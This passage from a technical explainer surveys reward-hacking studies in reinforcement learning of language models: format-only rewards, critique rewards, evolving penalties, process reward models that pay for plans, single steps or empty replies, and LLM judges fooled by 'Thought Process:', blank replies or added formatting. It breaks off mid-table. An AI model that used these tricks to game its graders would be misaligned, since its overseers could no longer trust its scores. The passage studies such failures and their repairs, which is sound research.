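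The cause is easier to see when the reward is simple. In 2026, one researcher used GRPO to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final number inside answer tags. One run rewarded only the use of the tags, another rewarded only the presence of the right number anywhere in the reply, and a third combined the two rewards. The researcher measured accuracy separately by comparing the last number in each reply with the right answer.

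| Reward | Replies with answer tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Right number anywhere in the reply | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Both, weighted 0.3 for tags and 0.7 for the number | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

With the tags-only reward, most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps. By step 20, accuracy was down to 6% and 97% of replies had the tags. The researcher points out that once every reply in a group earns the full reward, all the advantages are zero and the reward provides no further training signal. This explains why accuracy never recovered, but not why it fell. It probably fell because the reward scored a random number in tags as highly as a careful solution, so nothing kept the policy writing careful solutions while training changed its behavior.

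In the second run, accuracy rose while the tags almost disappeared, the reverse of the first run. In both runs, the part of the task that the reward left out got worse. Adding that part back to the reward with a modest weight was enough to improve both.

In a fourth run, a format requirement inflated a reward that was supposed to measure correctness. A reply earned the reward only if the right number was inside the tags. The success rate by this measure rose from 10% to 27%, mostly because the model learned to put its answers inside the tags. The share of replies with tags rose from 42% to 89%, while accuracy measured by the last number in the reply rose only from about 26.5% to 28.2%.

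These were single runs of a very small model, so the exact figures may not repeat, but the drop from 22.8% to 2.5% is too large to be measurement noise. Every reply had the required tags, so the replies were wrong rather than visibly unfinished.

### Rewarding coverage

A reward that counts what an answer includes can fail in the opposite direction. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. Such a model has only two options, so it can often choose correctly for bad reasons. The researchers found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with flawed critiques, so they added a reward for critiques that matched those written by people.

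The team first scored the model's critiques by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques. The training reward rose while benchmark results fell, although the team gives no figures for either.

Suppose a person names three faults. A focused critique makes three points, two of which match, so its recall is 0.67. A sprawling critique makes 20 points that include all three faults, so its recall is 1, even though the other 17 points match none of the faults. The team instead adopted the F1 score, which also accounts for precision, the share of the model's points that match. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. The focused critique still scores 0.67, but the sprawling one drops to 0.26.

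Recall had looked like the best choice before training, when the critiques had not yet been optimised for it. The team had labelled 49 model-written critiques as sound or flawed, and recall matched 46 of the labels, more than any other measure they tried. F1 matched 42 with the same grading model and the same human critiques.

The F1 score did not end the problem. After longer training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, probably because the grader counted each repetition as another match. This time the divergence was visible within the training statistics: the reward for critiques rose unreasonably while the reward for choosing the better answer fell. Wang and colleagues then told the grader to check for repetition first. In their final design, a critique earns its bonus only if the choice is also right. Across seven tests, the reward for critiques raised average accuracy from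 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8%, but that is not the average of the seven scores it lists.)

### Penalties that change during training

Each of these repairs came after someone had noticed the particular fault. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate the noticing. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the preference reward model as the main signal and adds a list of penalties that changes as the policy does:

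1. Every five training steps, a large language model receives 32 recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts, with their reward scores and a label showing whether each scored above or below its group's average.
2. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring answers, since training already discourages the others. It describes each flaw so that a judge can recognise it in a single answer.
3. A proposed penalty must have evidence from at least two prompts and must not duplicate an existing one. At most one joins the list each time.
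4. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the whole list. The training reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies.
5. When none of the sampled answers shows a flaw any longer, its penalty leaves the list.

In the three-answer example, one such penalty would lower answer C's score from 0.9 to 0.4, below answer A's 0.7, without changing the reward model.

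Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling replies and short stories. Both runs for each task started from the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and lasted 200 steps. The reward model for counselling was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the one for stories on readers' preferences. They checked the results on separate benchmarks, also graded by language models.

| Task (benchmark scale) | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark, steps 150–200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
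|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1–6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling (1–6) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories (0–100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories (0–100) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the run with the lower reward score produced better answers. The penalties also raised the peak benchmark scores, which early stopping alone could not have done. Even with the penalties, both scores still ended slightly below their peaks.

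The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmarks, so its grades could have favoured the new method. Two other models regraded the counselling conversations, and both sets of scores showed a gain at least as large. The team did not repeat this check for the stories, and no human clinicians or readers graded the results.

Most of the flaws were overused patterns. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Other counselling replies asked several questions at once or explained the science behind a simple exercise. These faults are padding and repetition rather than omission. The closest to an omission was a reply that gave the patient a list of options and left them to choose the direction of the conversation, rather than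 committing to one.

An alternative is to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this by adding about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. In each new comparison, an answer without the discovered flaws beat one with them. The reward model's accuracy on its own test rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the policy's reward again kept rising while its score on the counselling benchmark rose and then fell, and most of the flaws were new.

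Dynalize can correct a flaw only if some answers in a group have it and others don't. If every answer leaves out the result, each loses the same 0.5, so the penalty has no effect under GRPO.

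## Process rewards: models that plan a solution and never give it

A process reward model, which DeepSeek chose not to use for R1, scores each step of a solution. A rule-based check gives a long solution one score at the end, whereas step scores can show where the solution went wrong, and they don't require a known answer. But a step can be correct without helping to solve the problem, so a policy can get high scores without solving it.

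*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the way training turns step scores into credit, and proposed an alternative called PURE. Its process reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions. The reward model did well on standard tests. When it chose among 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, it scored 57.5, compared with 56.5 for the best earlier model.

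The team then used it to train three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Each policy wrote eight answers per problem, with a blank line marking the end of each step.

### Summed credit and minimum credit

A step affects everything that comes after it, so its credit usually includes later rewards. The standard rule adds them up:

summed credit of step t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

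Here r_t is the score of step t, and γ is a discount factor that can make distant rewards count for less. With γ = 1, every later step counts in full. Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum:

minimum credit of step t = min(r_t, …, r_n) up to and including the worst step, and 0 after it.

They took the idea from best-of-N selection, where researchers often rate a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step.

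Suppose a policy writes three planning steps and then three solving steps that contain mistakes. With invented scores and γ = 1, the two rules give:

| Step | Score | Summed credit | Minimum credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 6 (solving) | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

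Real training also subtracts a baseline computed from other answers to the same problem, which the table leaves out. Under summed credit, the planning steps become more likely and the solving steps less likely. The full answer earns 1.9, but stopping after the plan would have earned 2.5. The policy could earn about 0.8 more for each planning step it adds.

Under minimum credit, the planning steps lose probability along with the mistakes they led to, and extra planning steps add no reward because they can't raise the minimum. But stopping after the plan still earns a higher reward, since the lowest planning score is 0.8 and the full answer gets −0.4. Cutting off the end of a solution can never lower its minimum if the earlier steps keep their scores, so even a complete and correct solution can at best match the reward for its opening steps. Under summed credit, stopping early raises the reward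 only when the remaining scores would add up to less than zero. The minimum rule therefore removes the incentive to add planning steps but leaves an incentive to stop early, which suggests why hacking can return.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the minimum. They multiply each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1, so low scores get nearly all the weight. They then add up the results as usual. In the example, the first five steps receive about −0.37 each and the last receives −0.08.

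One answer from their training has three planning steps followed by six solving steps. The planning steps have summed credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the solving steps all have negative ones, from −0.17 to −1.24. One solving step scored 0.90, but the mistakes after it made its summed credit negative. Under the minimum rule, all nine steps have slightly negative credit, and the first wrong step has the lowest.

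### Collapse at step 25, or at step 270

With summed credit, training of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With minimum credit, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows average accuracy at the best saved point of each minimum-credit run, alongside the accuracy of runs that rewarded only correct final answers.

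| Policy | Before training | Process reward only | Correct answers only | Process reward, plus known answers for a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The printed 49.3% appears to be an error, since the five scores average 48.3%, the same as for the run that rewarded only correct answers. Much of the mixed reward's lead also comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the process reward alone scored 60.0%. On the other four, its average lead was about 0.6 points. The other two policies gained two to three points from the known answers, so the benefit is plausible but smaller than the 53.3% average makes it look.

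Reporting only the best checkpoint also leaves out what happened later in training. In the process-only run of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy, the process reward rose from step 270 while the share of verified correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues could see this because they had logged correctness without using it in training. All their process-only runs eventually failed this way, even at half the learning rate of the other runs. They conclude that hacking is inevitable when a process reward model is the only source of reward, and they recommend providing known answers for about 10% of the problems.

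*PRPO* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to fluctuating step rewards, which give conflicting signals within one answer. It accepts that the minimum rule can prevent the collapse but objects that the rule discards most of the information in the step scores, especially the high ones.

### Plans, single steps and empty replies

Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of hack. Summed credit encourages one of them, planning without solving. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, a policy wrote seven steps with headings. It recommended, among other things, rewriting the terms with trigonometric identities, combining constants, and looking for relationships between the angles. Under the last heading, for the final value, it only advised adding up the earlier results, which it had never computed. A grader looking for false statements would find little to mark down, even though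 the answer, 12, never appears.

A second hack is to write the whole solution as one step. It appeared when the team used a different baseline, which subtracted the other answers' average step reward once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total reward of 0.8, a one-step answer keeps 0.7 and an eight-step answer keeps nothing. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines between steps, so the reward model scored the entire solution as a single step. One such answer is complete but wrong: the policy misplaces a triangle on the coordinate plane and gets √545 for a length that should be 30. To remedy this hack, the team used a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

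In the third hack, the most common one in process-only runs, the policy gives no solution. Policies output "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and still received high rewards.

Cheng and colleagues attribute these rewards to the fact that a process reward model scores each step using only the problem and the text up to and including that step. Step 1 therefore gets the same score whether or not step 2 exists. A harmless first sentence is acceptable at the start of a full solution, so it scores just as well when it is the entire reply. A policy that stops early also keeps the scores of the steps it has already written.

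This explains why the reward model can't detect a missing ending. It doesn't fully explain a high score for the reply "Happy Birthday." because that reply is plainly irrelevant even if more text follows. The score also depends on the labels the model was trained on.

### Different labels, different hacks

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, tested the effect of the labels by rerunning PURE's code with minimum credit. They trained two process reward models on the same PRM800K solutions, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One learned from the human labels, and the other learned only from the probabilities that the Qwen model itself assigned to different positions of the first mistake. The two looked equally good at choosing the best of eight answers, averaging 60.0% and 60.1% accuracy.

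The two reward models gave very different results when used for training. With the human-labelled reward model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy collapsed in fewer than 50 steps and ended up producing empty replies or bare line breaks, which the reward model scored at about 0.65. All three policies eventually hacked this reward model, even when the team added known answers for a tenth of the problems. In one comparison, the hacking began earlier with the known answers than without them. With the unsupervised reward model, both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed all 532 steps with no sign of hacking.

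These results weaken two of PURE's conclusions. Hacking under a process reward alone is not inevitable, at least in runs of this length, and known answers for 10% of the problems do not reliably prevent it. Gadetsky and colleagues weighted the two rewards equally and suggest that a larger weight or more known answers might help.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B policy learned to hack the unsupervised reward model too. At around step 100, it began writing one correct opening step and stopping. One problem asks for c, given that the parabola y = x² + bx + c passes through (−1, −11) and (3, 17). The policy replied only that one starts by using the two given points, and received a reward of 0.98. Another problem asks for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3. The policy wrote the two equations 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, then stopped, and received 0.99. A few more lines of algebra would have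 given the answers, −7 and 7. Unlike "Happy Birthday.", these replies are relevant and contain nothing false, but they are unfinished.

The team trained a third reward model to separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method, using the ordinary supervised method on labels generated by the unsupervised reward model. The empty replies disappeared, and the Qwen2.5-7B policy instead wrote its full solution as one long step. The kind of hack therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method, though the team tested this on only one policy. The sample answer shown from that run is complete and correct, so the single-step format does not always make the answer incomplete or wrong.

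### An opening line with full marks

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The reward was the lowest score that a published Qwen process reward model assigned to any step of the answer. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy dropped to 0%. The policy's only output was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

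The sentence contains no mistakes because it contains no mathematics. Judges that have the reference answer have also accepted openings like it. Under the minimum rule, stopping early gains the most when a full attempt would contain an error, as most serious attempts by such a small model would. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, credits the minimum rule with preventing models from producing "thinking" steps without solving the problem, but this run is a clear counterexample.

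Tiwari and colleagues also trained the policy with a process reward model from Skywork, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, using its score for the last step as the reward. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3% or 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the team reworded the trained policy's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. A model that rewards progress may therefore discourage empty openings but still overrate answers that only appear to make progress.

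### Reading the whole answer first

Cheng and colleagues hoped that generative process reward models would solve the problem of empty replies, since these models process the complete answer before giving a verdict and can detect a missing ending. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of generative reward model. One gives only a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer, another first marks each step as correct or incorrect, and the most detailed also explains each mark. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, received a reward of 1 for a final "yes".

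The policy hacked these reward models differently. After a failed attempt at the problem, it appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, with its solution. The reward models scored the appended problem and gave full reward. With the two models that mark solution steps, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. The verdict-only model seemed to work well until training step 400 and then failed suddenly. In each case, accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to almost zero.

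In one example, Aya walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. Given her total time at two speeds, the policy has to find how many minutes the outing takes at a third. It correctly works out that her slowest speed is 2.5 kilometres per hour, but submits 2.5 as its answer without doing the remaining calculation, which gives 204 minutes. The policy then correctly multiplies a small matrix by −1/2 and repeats that exercise. The reward model gave the whole text 1.0. The answer to Aya's problem is incomplete in much the same way as the parabola reply, but here a finished solution to a different problem hides the omission.

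Rahman and colleagues fixed this with format rules. An answer earns nothing unless it has exactly one answer tag and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. With these rules, training with the most detailed reward model raised the policy's average score on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a reward based on known answers. The rules prevent the policy from changing the subject, but they can't detect that 2.5 is a speed when the problem asks for a time, so the reward model still has to do that.

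Using the step marks directly in the reward caused further trouble. One version of the reward was

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict.

The step term is worth 0.32 when one step in five is wrong, but 0.39 when the policy splits the correct work into more steps so that only one in 40 is wrong. The policy learned to write more steps. It solved the same problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, getting the correct answer of 70 both times. Another version divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and the policy then put its whole solution inside a single step tag, much as in PURE's one-step hack.

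### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

The unfinished replies earned high rewards because a correct step counted as a good one. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, score a partial solution by how much it helps. They define the gain of a partial solution p to a problem x as

gain = P(solve x, starting from p) − P(solve x, starting from nothing).

To estimate how useful a partial solution is, the researchers had six small language models each attempt every problem eight times with it and eight times without it. They then trained a reward model to rank partial solutions by their average gain. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each new segment of an answer is the change it makes to the predicted usefulness.

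Suppose the small models solve a problem 30% of the time from scratch, 32% after reading a plan, and 70% after reading the plan and the key equation. The plan then earns 0.02 and the equation 0.38. A bare promise to solve the problem earns about nothing. Repeating the plan doesn't help either, because the rewards add up to the final success rate minus the initial one, regardless of the number of steps.

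Zhou and colleagues compared this reward with two process rewards that are more conventional, one based on whether each step is correct and the other on how likely a partial solution is to succeed. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy with each reward. All figures are average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

| Process reward | Process reward only | With a reward for correct final answers |
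|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 47.89% | 53.55% |
| Chance of success | 48.78% | 49.22% |
| Gain | 57.21% | 58.09% |

A reward for correct final answers alone reached 55.21%, and adding either conventional process reward lowered that result. With the conventional rewards alone, accuracy rose and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the policy's answers became longer and earned high process scores, whereas the PURE runs produced empty replies. A process reward can thus favour padding in one setup and omission in another, so answer length alone is not a reliable warning sign. The gain method still needs problems with checkable answers to build its training data, and Zhou and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

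The same conflict arises when a model acts over many turns. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, a job that can take dozens of turns of inspecting footage and using tools. A judge model scored each turn, and a fixed check, a different judge or both scored the finished edit. The advantage for each turn was

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage,

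with λ = 0.5. The process reward initially improved tool use and encouraged the policy to look at the footage. Later in training it kept rising while outcome scores and the share of completed tasks fell. The policy reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Each inspection may look sensible by itself, but the task requires a finished edit.

Zhao and colleagues kept the early benefit by reducing λ to zero between updates 20 and 30 of a 50-update run. The final model scored 0.447 on new tasks, compared with 0.413 for training on the outcome reward alone and 0.284 before training. The largest gain was on the longest type of task, where models scored 0.201 with the outcome reward alone, 0.239 with a constant process reward and 0.293 with a declining one. On the three shorter types, the constant process reward did worse than the outcome reward alone.

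## Judges that accept an answer with no answer in it

A process reward model is not given the correct answer, which helps explain how one could give full marks to a reply that only promised to solve the problem. But two training runs also went wrong with judges that had the correct answer in their prompts and only had to compare the policy's final answer with it. In one, the policy stopped answering and the judge kept rewarding it, although a reply with no final answer should be the easiest kind to reject. In the other, the policy surrounded mostly wrong answers with headings and bullet points, and its score rose steeply on questions that were not in its training data.

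### A policy that stopped after two words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection of questions and answers from the web. The model wrote four replies to each question. A 72-billion-parameter judge from the same model family received the question, the reference answer and one reply, and output YES or NO. The reward was 1 for YES and 0 for NO.

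The run collapsed, with replies shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the KL divergence from the starting model rising sharply. After training, the team gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the other replies were variations on these openings. The judge marked about 90% of the replies as correct, but the true accuracy was about zero because the openings contained no answers.

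Training probably favoured such replies because their average reward was higher. Suppose serious attempts are right half the time and the judge grades them accurately. Their average reward is then 0.5, compared with about 0.9 for the bare opening. The difference is largest on hard questions, where a serious attempt usually gets no reward. But the same network answers every question, so the habit can spread to questions it could have solved.

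The run did have a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, but this was probably too small to help. If a policy always gives the same reply, its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gave that reply. For a reply that the starting model gave once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8 and the penalty is 0.14, so the policy would keep most of its 0.9. (This leaves out the rescaling of rewards that the team also used.)

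### Good at grading real answers, bad at rejecting empty ones

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges on ten replies with no content, including a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. They paired these replies with questions from five test sets, so any YES was a false positive. The general-purpose judges had instructions in their prompt to reject any solution that was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The table's last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of how well judges grade ordinary answers.

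| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one test set | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

A developer who relied on the last column would choose the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge over the 7-billion-parameter one, although the larger one accepted five times as many empty replies. The proprietary models did better on average but still had high error rates in some cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in MATH. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show the error rates of current judges.

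Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept empty replies because they solve the question themselves, compare their own solution with the reference answer, and output YES when those two match. When the team removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge nothing to solve, the large Qwen judge's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The large Qwen judge also accepted empty replies more often on easy school problems than on competition problems, which fits the explanation, but LLaMA3-70B did the opposite.

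Asking the judge to reason first was less reliable. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five gradings, the large Qwen judge's overall rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the small one's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried 13 kinds of fake answer on the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which accepted them only 1.2% of the time on average. For empty symbols such as a lone bracket, the rate was 0.4%. Their questions, fake answers and prompts all differed from those of Zhao and colleagues, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Developers should therefore measure the false-positive rate with the judge, prompt and questions they plan to use in training.

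### Training the judge on first sentences

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge with examples of solutions that stop too early. They began with 160,000 graded replies that an earlier team had used to train a judge. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it NO.

One of these questions lists the donations of 40 students and asks for the mode, the median and the average, which are 50, 50 and 55 yuan. The first sentence of the solution only states that these three numbers have to be found. It is a good example of what the judge has to learn to reject, because it mentions every required item without giving any of the values.

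The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all 180,000 examples. The earlier team had trained the same model on the original 160,000, so comparing the two judges isolates the effect of the added sentences.

| Measure | Original training data | With 20,000 first sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty replies accepted, average | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest rate for one reply on one test set | 11.5% | 2.9% |
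| Agreement with GPT-4o (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Agreement with human graders (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 82.5% | 84.4% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two graders each mark half the answers correct, they agree on 50% by chance, and actual agreement on 95% gives a kappa of 0.90. The table shows no sign that training on 20,000 extra rejections made the judge too strict. Its agreement with GPT-4o on 2,500 ordinary replies stayed the same, and its agreement with human graders on 500 of those replies barely changed.

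The added sentences account for only the last part of the improvement, however. Before any fine-tuning, the Qwen model accepted 12.6% of the empty replies, while the judge trained on the original data accepted only 1.1%. The two trained judges also had a different prompt from the untrained model. The labels in the original data came from Qwen2.5-72B, the model that had rewarded the collapsed policy. Apparently a judge that accepts empty replies can still produce good training labels if the replies it grades are real attempts.

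A low false-positive rate in a test also doesn't guarantee a stable training run. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that the repair has been tested only offline, with no policy trying to exploit the new judge. They also describe a related repair that was tested in training. Its developers searched for short symbols that a judge would accept, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found other symbols that the repaired judges accepted about 9% to 31% of the time.

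### Why the same flaw ruins some runs and spares others

Gupta and Joshi argue that the damage from a grading error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Whether the policy does so depends partly on chance. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a policy on MATH problems ten times against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, changing only the random seed. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly to empty replies.

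The text that the policy writes alongside the rewarded feature also matters. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to a faultless grader for decimal arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In each run, the grader also accepted any reply that contained a chosen word, even if the result was wrong.

When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it but still worked out the sum. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the faultless grader. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. The policy had learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output. For the sum above, which comes to 79.637, it gave −33.054.

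Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the advantage each reply would have had under the faultless grader, averaged over the replies that contain the rewarded feature. If two of four replies to a question are right, for example, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A positive average means the feature tends to accompany right answers, so rewarding it stalls progress without destroying what the policy can do. If the average is negative, a common feature leads to collapse, while a rare one usually fades because correct grading of the other replies works against it.

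The phrase "Thought process:" is harmless at the start of a full solution. In the collapsed run, the judge rewarded replies that stopped after the phrase. Such replies are always wrong, so their conditional advantage is negative whenever another reply in the group is right. By this account, either the starting model already stopped early fairly often, or training produced progressively shorter replies until only the phrase was left. Zhao and colleagues do not report which happened.

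Occasional correct grading may not be enough to prevent such a collapse. In the "python" experiment, using the faultless grader on every tenth step only slowed the decline. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse, although the policy kept writing the rewarded word.

### One run in sixteen

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, came across the second case while developing a way to train models to decline unanswerable questions without losing their other skills. Su trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. Some of the training questions came from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. For these, GPT-4o compared the reply with the reference answer and graded it correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only "correct" earned a reward. Su also tracked progress on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions never used in training, and GPT-4o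 graded those replies as well.

Fifteen runs looked normal. The exception was the run that trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HotpotQA alone. Its SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period.

The model was unlikely to have learned something general, although an improvement on questions from outside the training set normally suggests that. SimpleQA tests knowledge of particular facts, and rewards for answering other questions could hardly have taught a small model nearly all of them. The sudden jump also looked more like the discovery of a trick than gradual learning.

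### Looking for the reference answer

Su checked the grades with a simple program that searched each reply for the reference answer or its significant words. The table shows the results for a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions.

| Model and training | Contains the reference answer | Judged correct | Share of "correct" replies that lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
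| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

Converting the percentages to counts makes the result clearer. Before training, the judge marked 8 replies correct, and 7 of them contained the reference answer. After training on HotpotQA, it marked 47 correct, and again 7 contained the reference answer. All of the improvement came from replies without it. On HotpotQA itself, the judge accepted 50.7% of the trained model's replies, but only 16.0% contained the reference answer. (The post's opening summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the replies judged correct. According to the table it is a share of all replies.)

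String matching can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, and it can count a reply that mentions the right name only to reject it. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checks on mathematics, which are more elaborate than a word search, missed 14% of correct answers on average. But missed matches are unlikely to explain this gap. For the other three models in the table, the search found the reference answer at least as often as GPT-4o marked a reply correct. To explain the gap, the search would have to miss correct answers far more often for one model than for the other three.

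The search also can't distinguish a reply that gives a wrong name from one that gives no name. The 85% figure therefore shows that the judge accepted replies without the right answer, but not how many of them gave no answer.

A larger puzzle is that the curve for the HotpotQA-only run reaches about 95% on SimpleQA, while the table gives 31.3% for the same model at the end of training. On HotpotQA, the curve reaches about 95% and the table gives 50.7%. Su calls the fixed sample a cleaner snapshot but doesn't explain the gap. Both the curve and the table show a large rise in judged accuracy, so the finding stands, but the size of the rise is uncertain. The reference check applies only to the 31.3% figure.

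### The same grade five times

Su had GPT-4o grade the same replies five more times to check whether the first grading had been unusually generous. The SimpleQA scores ranged from 32.0% to 34.0%, and the HotpotQA scores from 48.7% to 51.3%. Between 95% and 97% of replies received the same grade every time.

Repeating a measurement reveals random error but not a bias that affects every repetition equally, so a grader with such a bias looks very dependable in this test. Training can also exploit a consistent mistake more easily than a random one, because the same kind of reply keeps earning the reward.

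The replies had become much longer and now used bold text, bullet points and labelled sections such as "Key context:" and "Final Answer:". On HotpotQA, 59% had section headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. Nobody had asked for this formatting. The tags-only experiment described earlier rewarded format by design, but here the reward was supposed to depend on the answer alone.

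### Changing only the formatting

To test whether the formatting raised the grades, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing replies without changing their answers, then had the GPT-4o judge grade them again. In a second round, another OpenAI model, labeled both GPT-5 and o3 in the post, did the reformatting.

| Test set | Model | Original replies | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the second model |
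|---|---|---|---|---|
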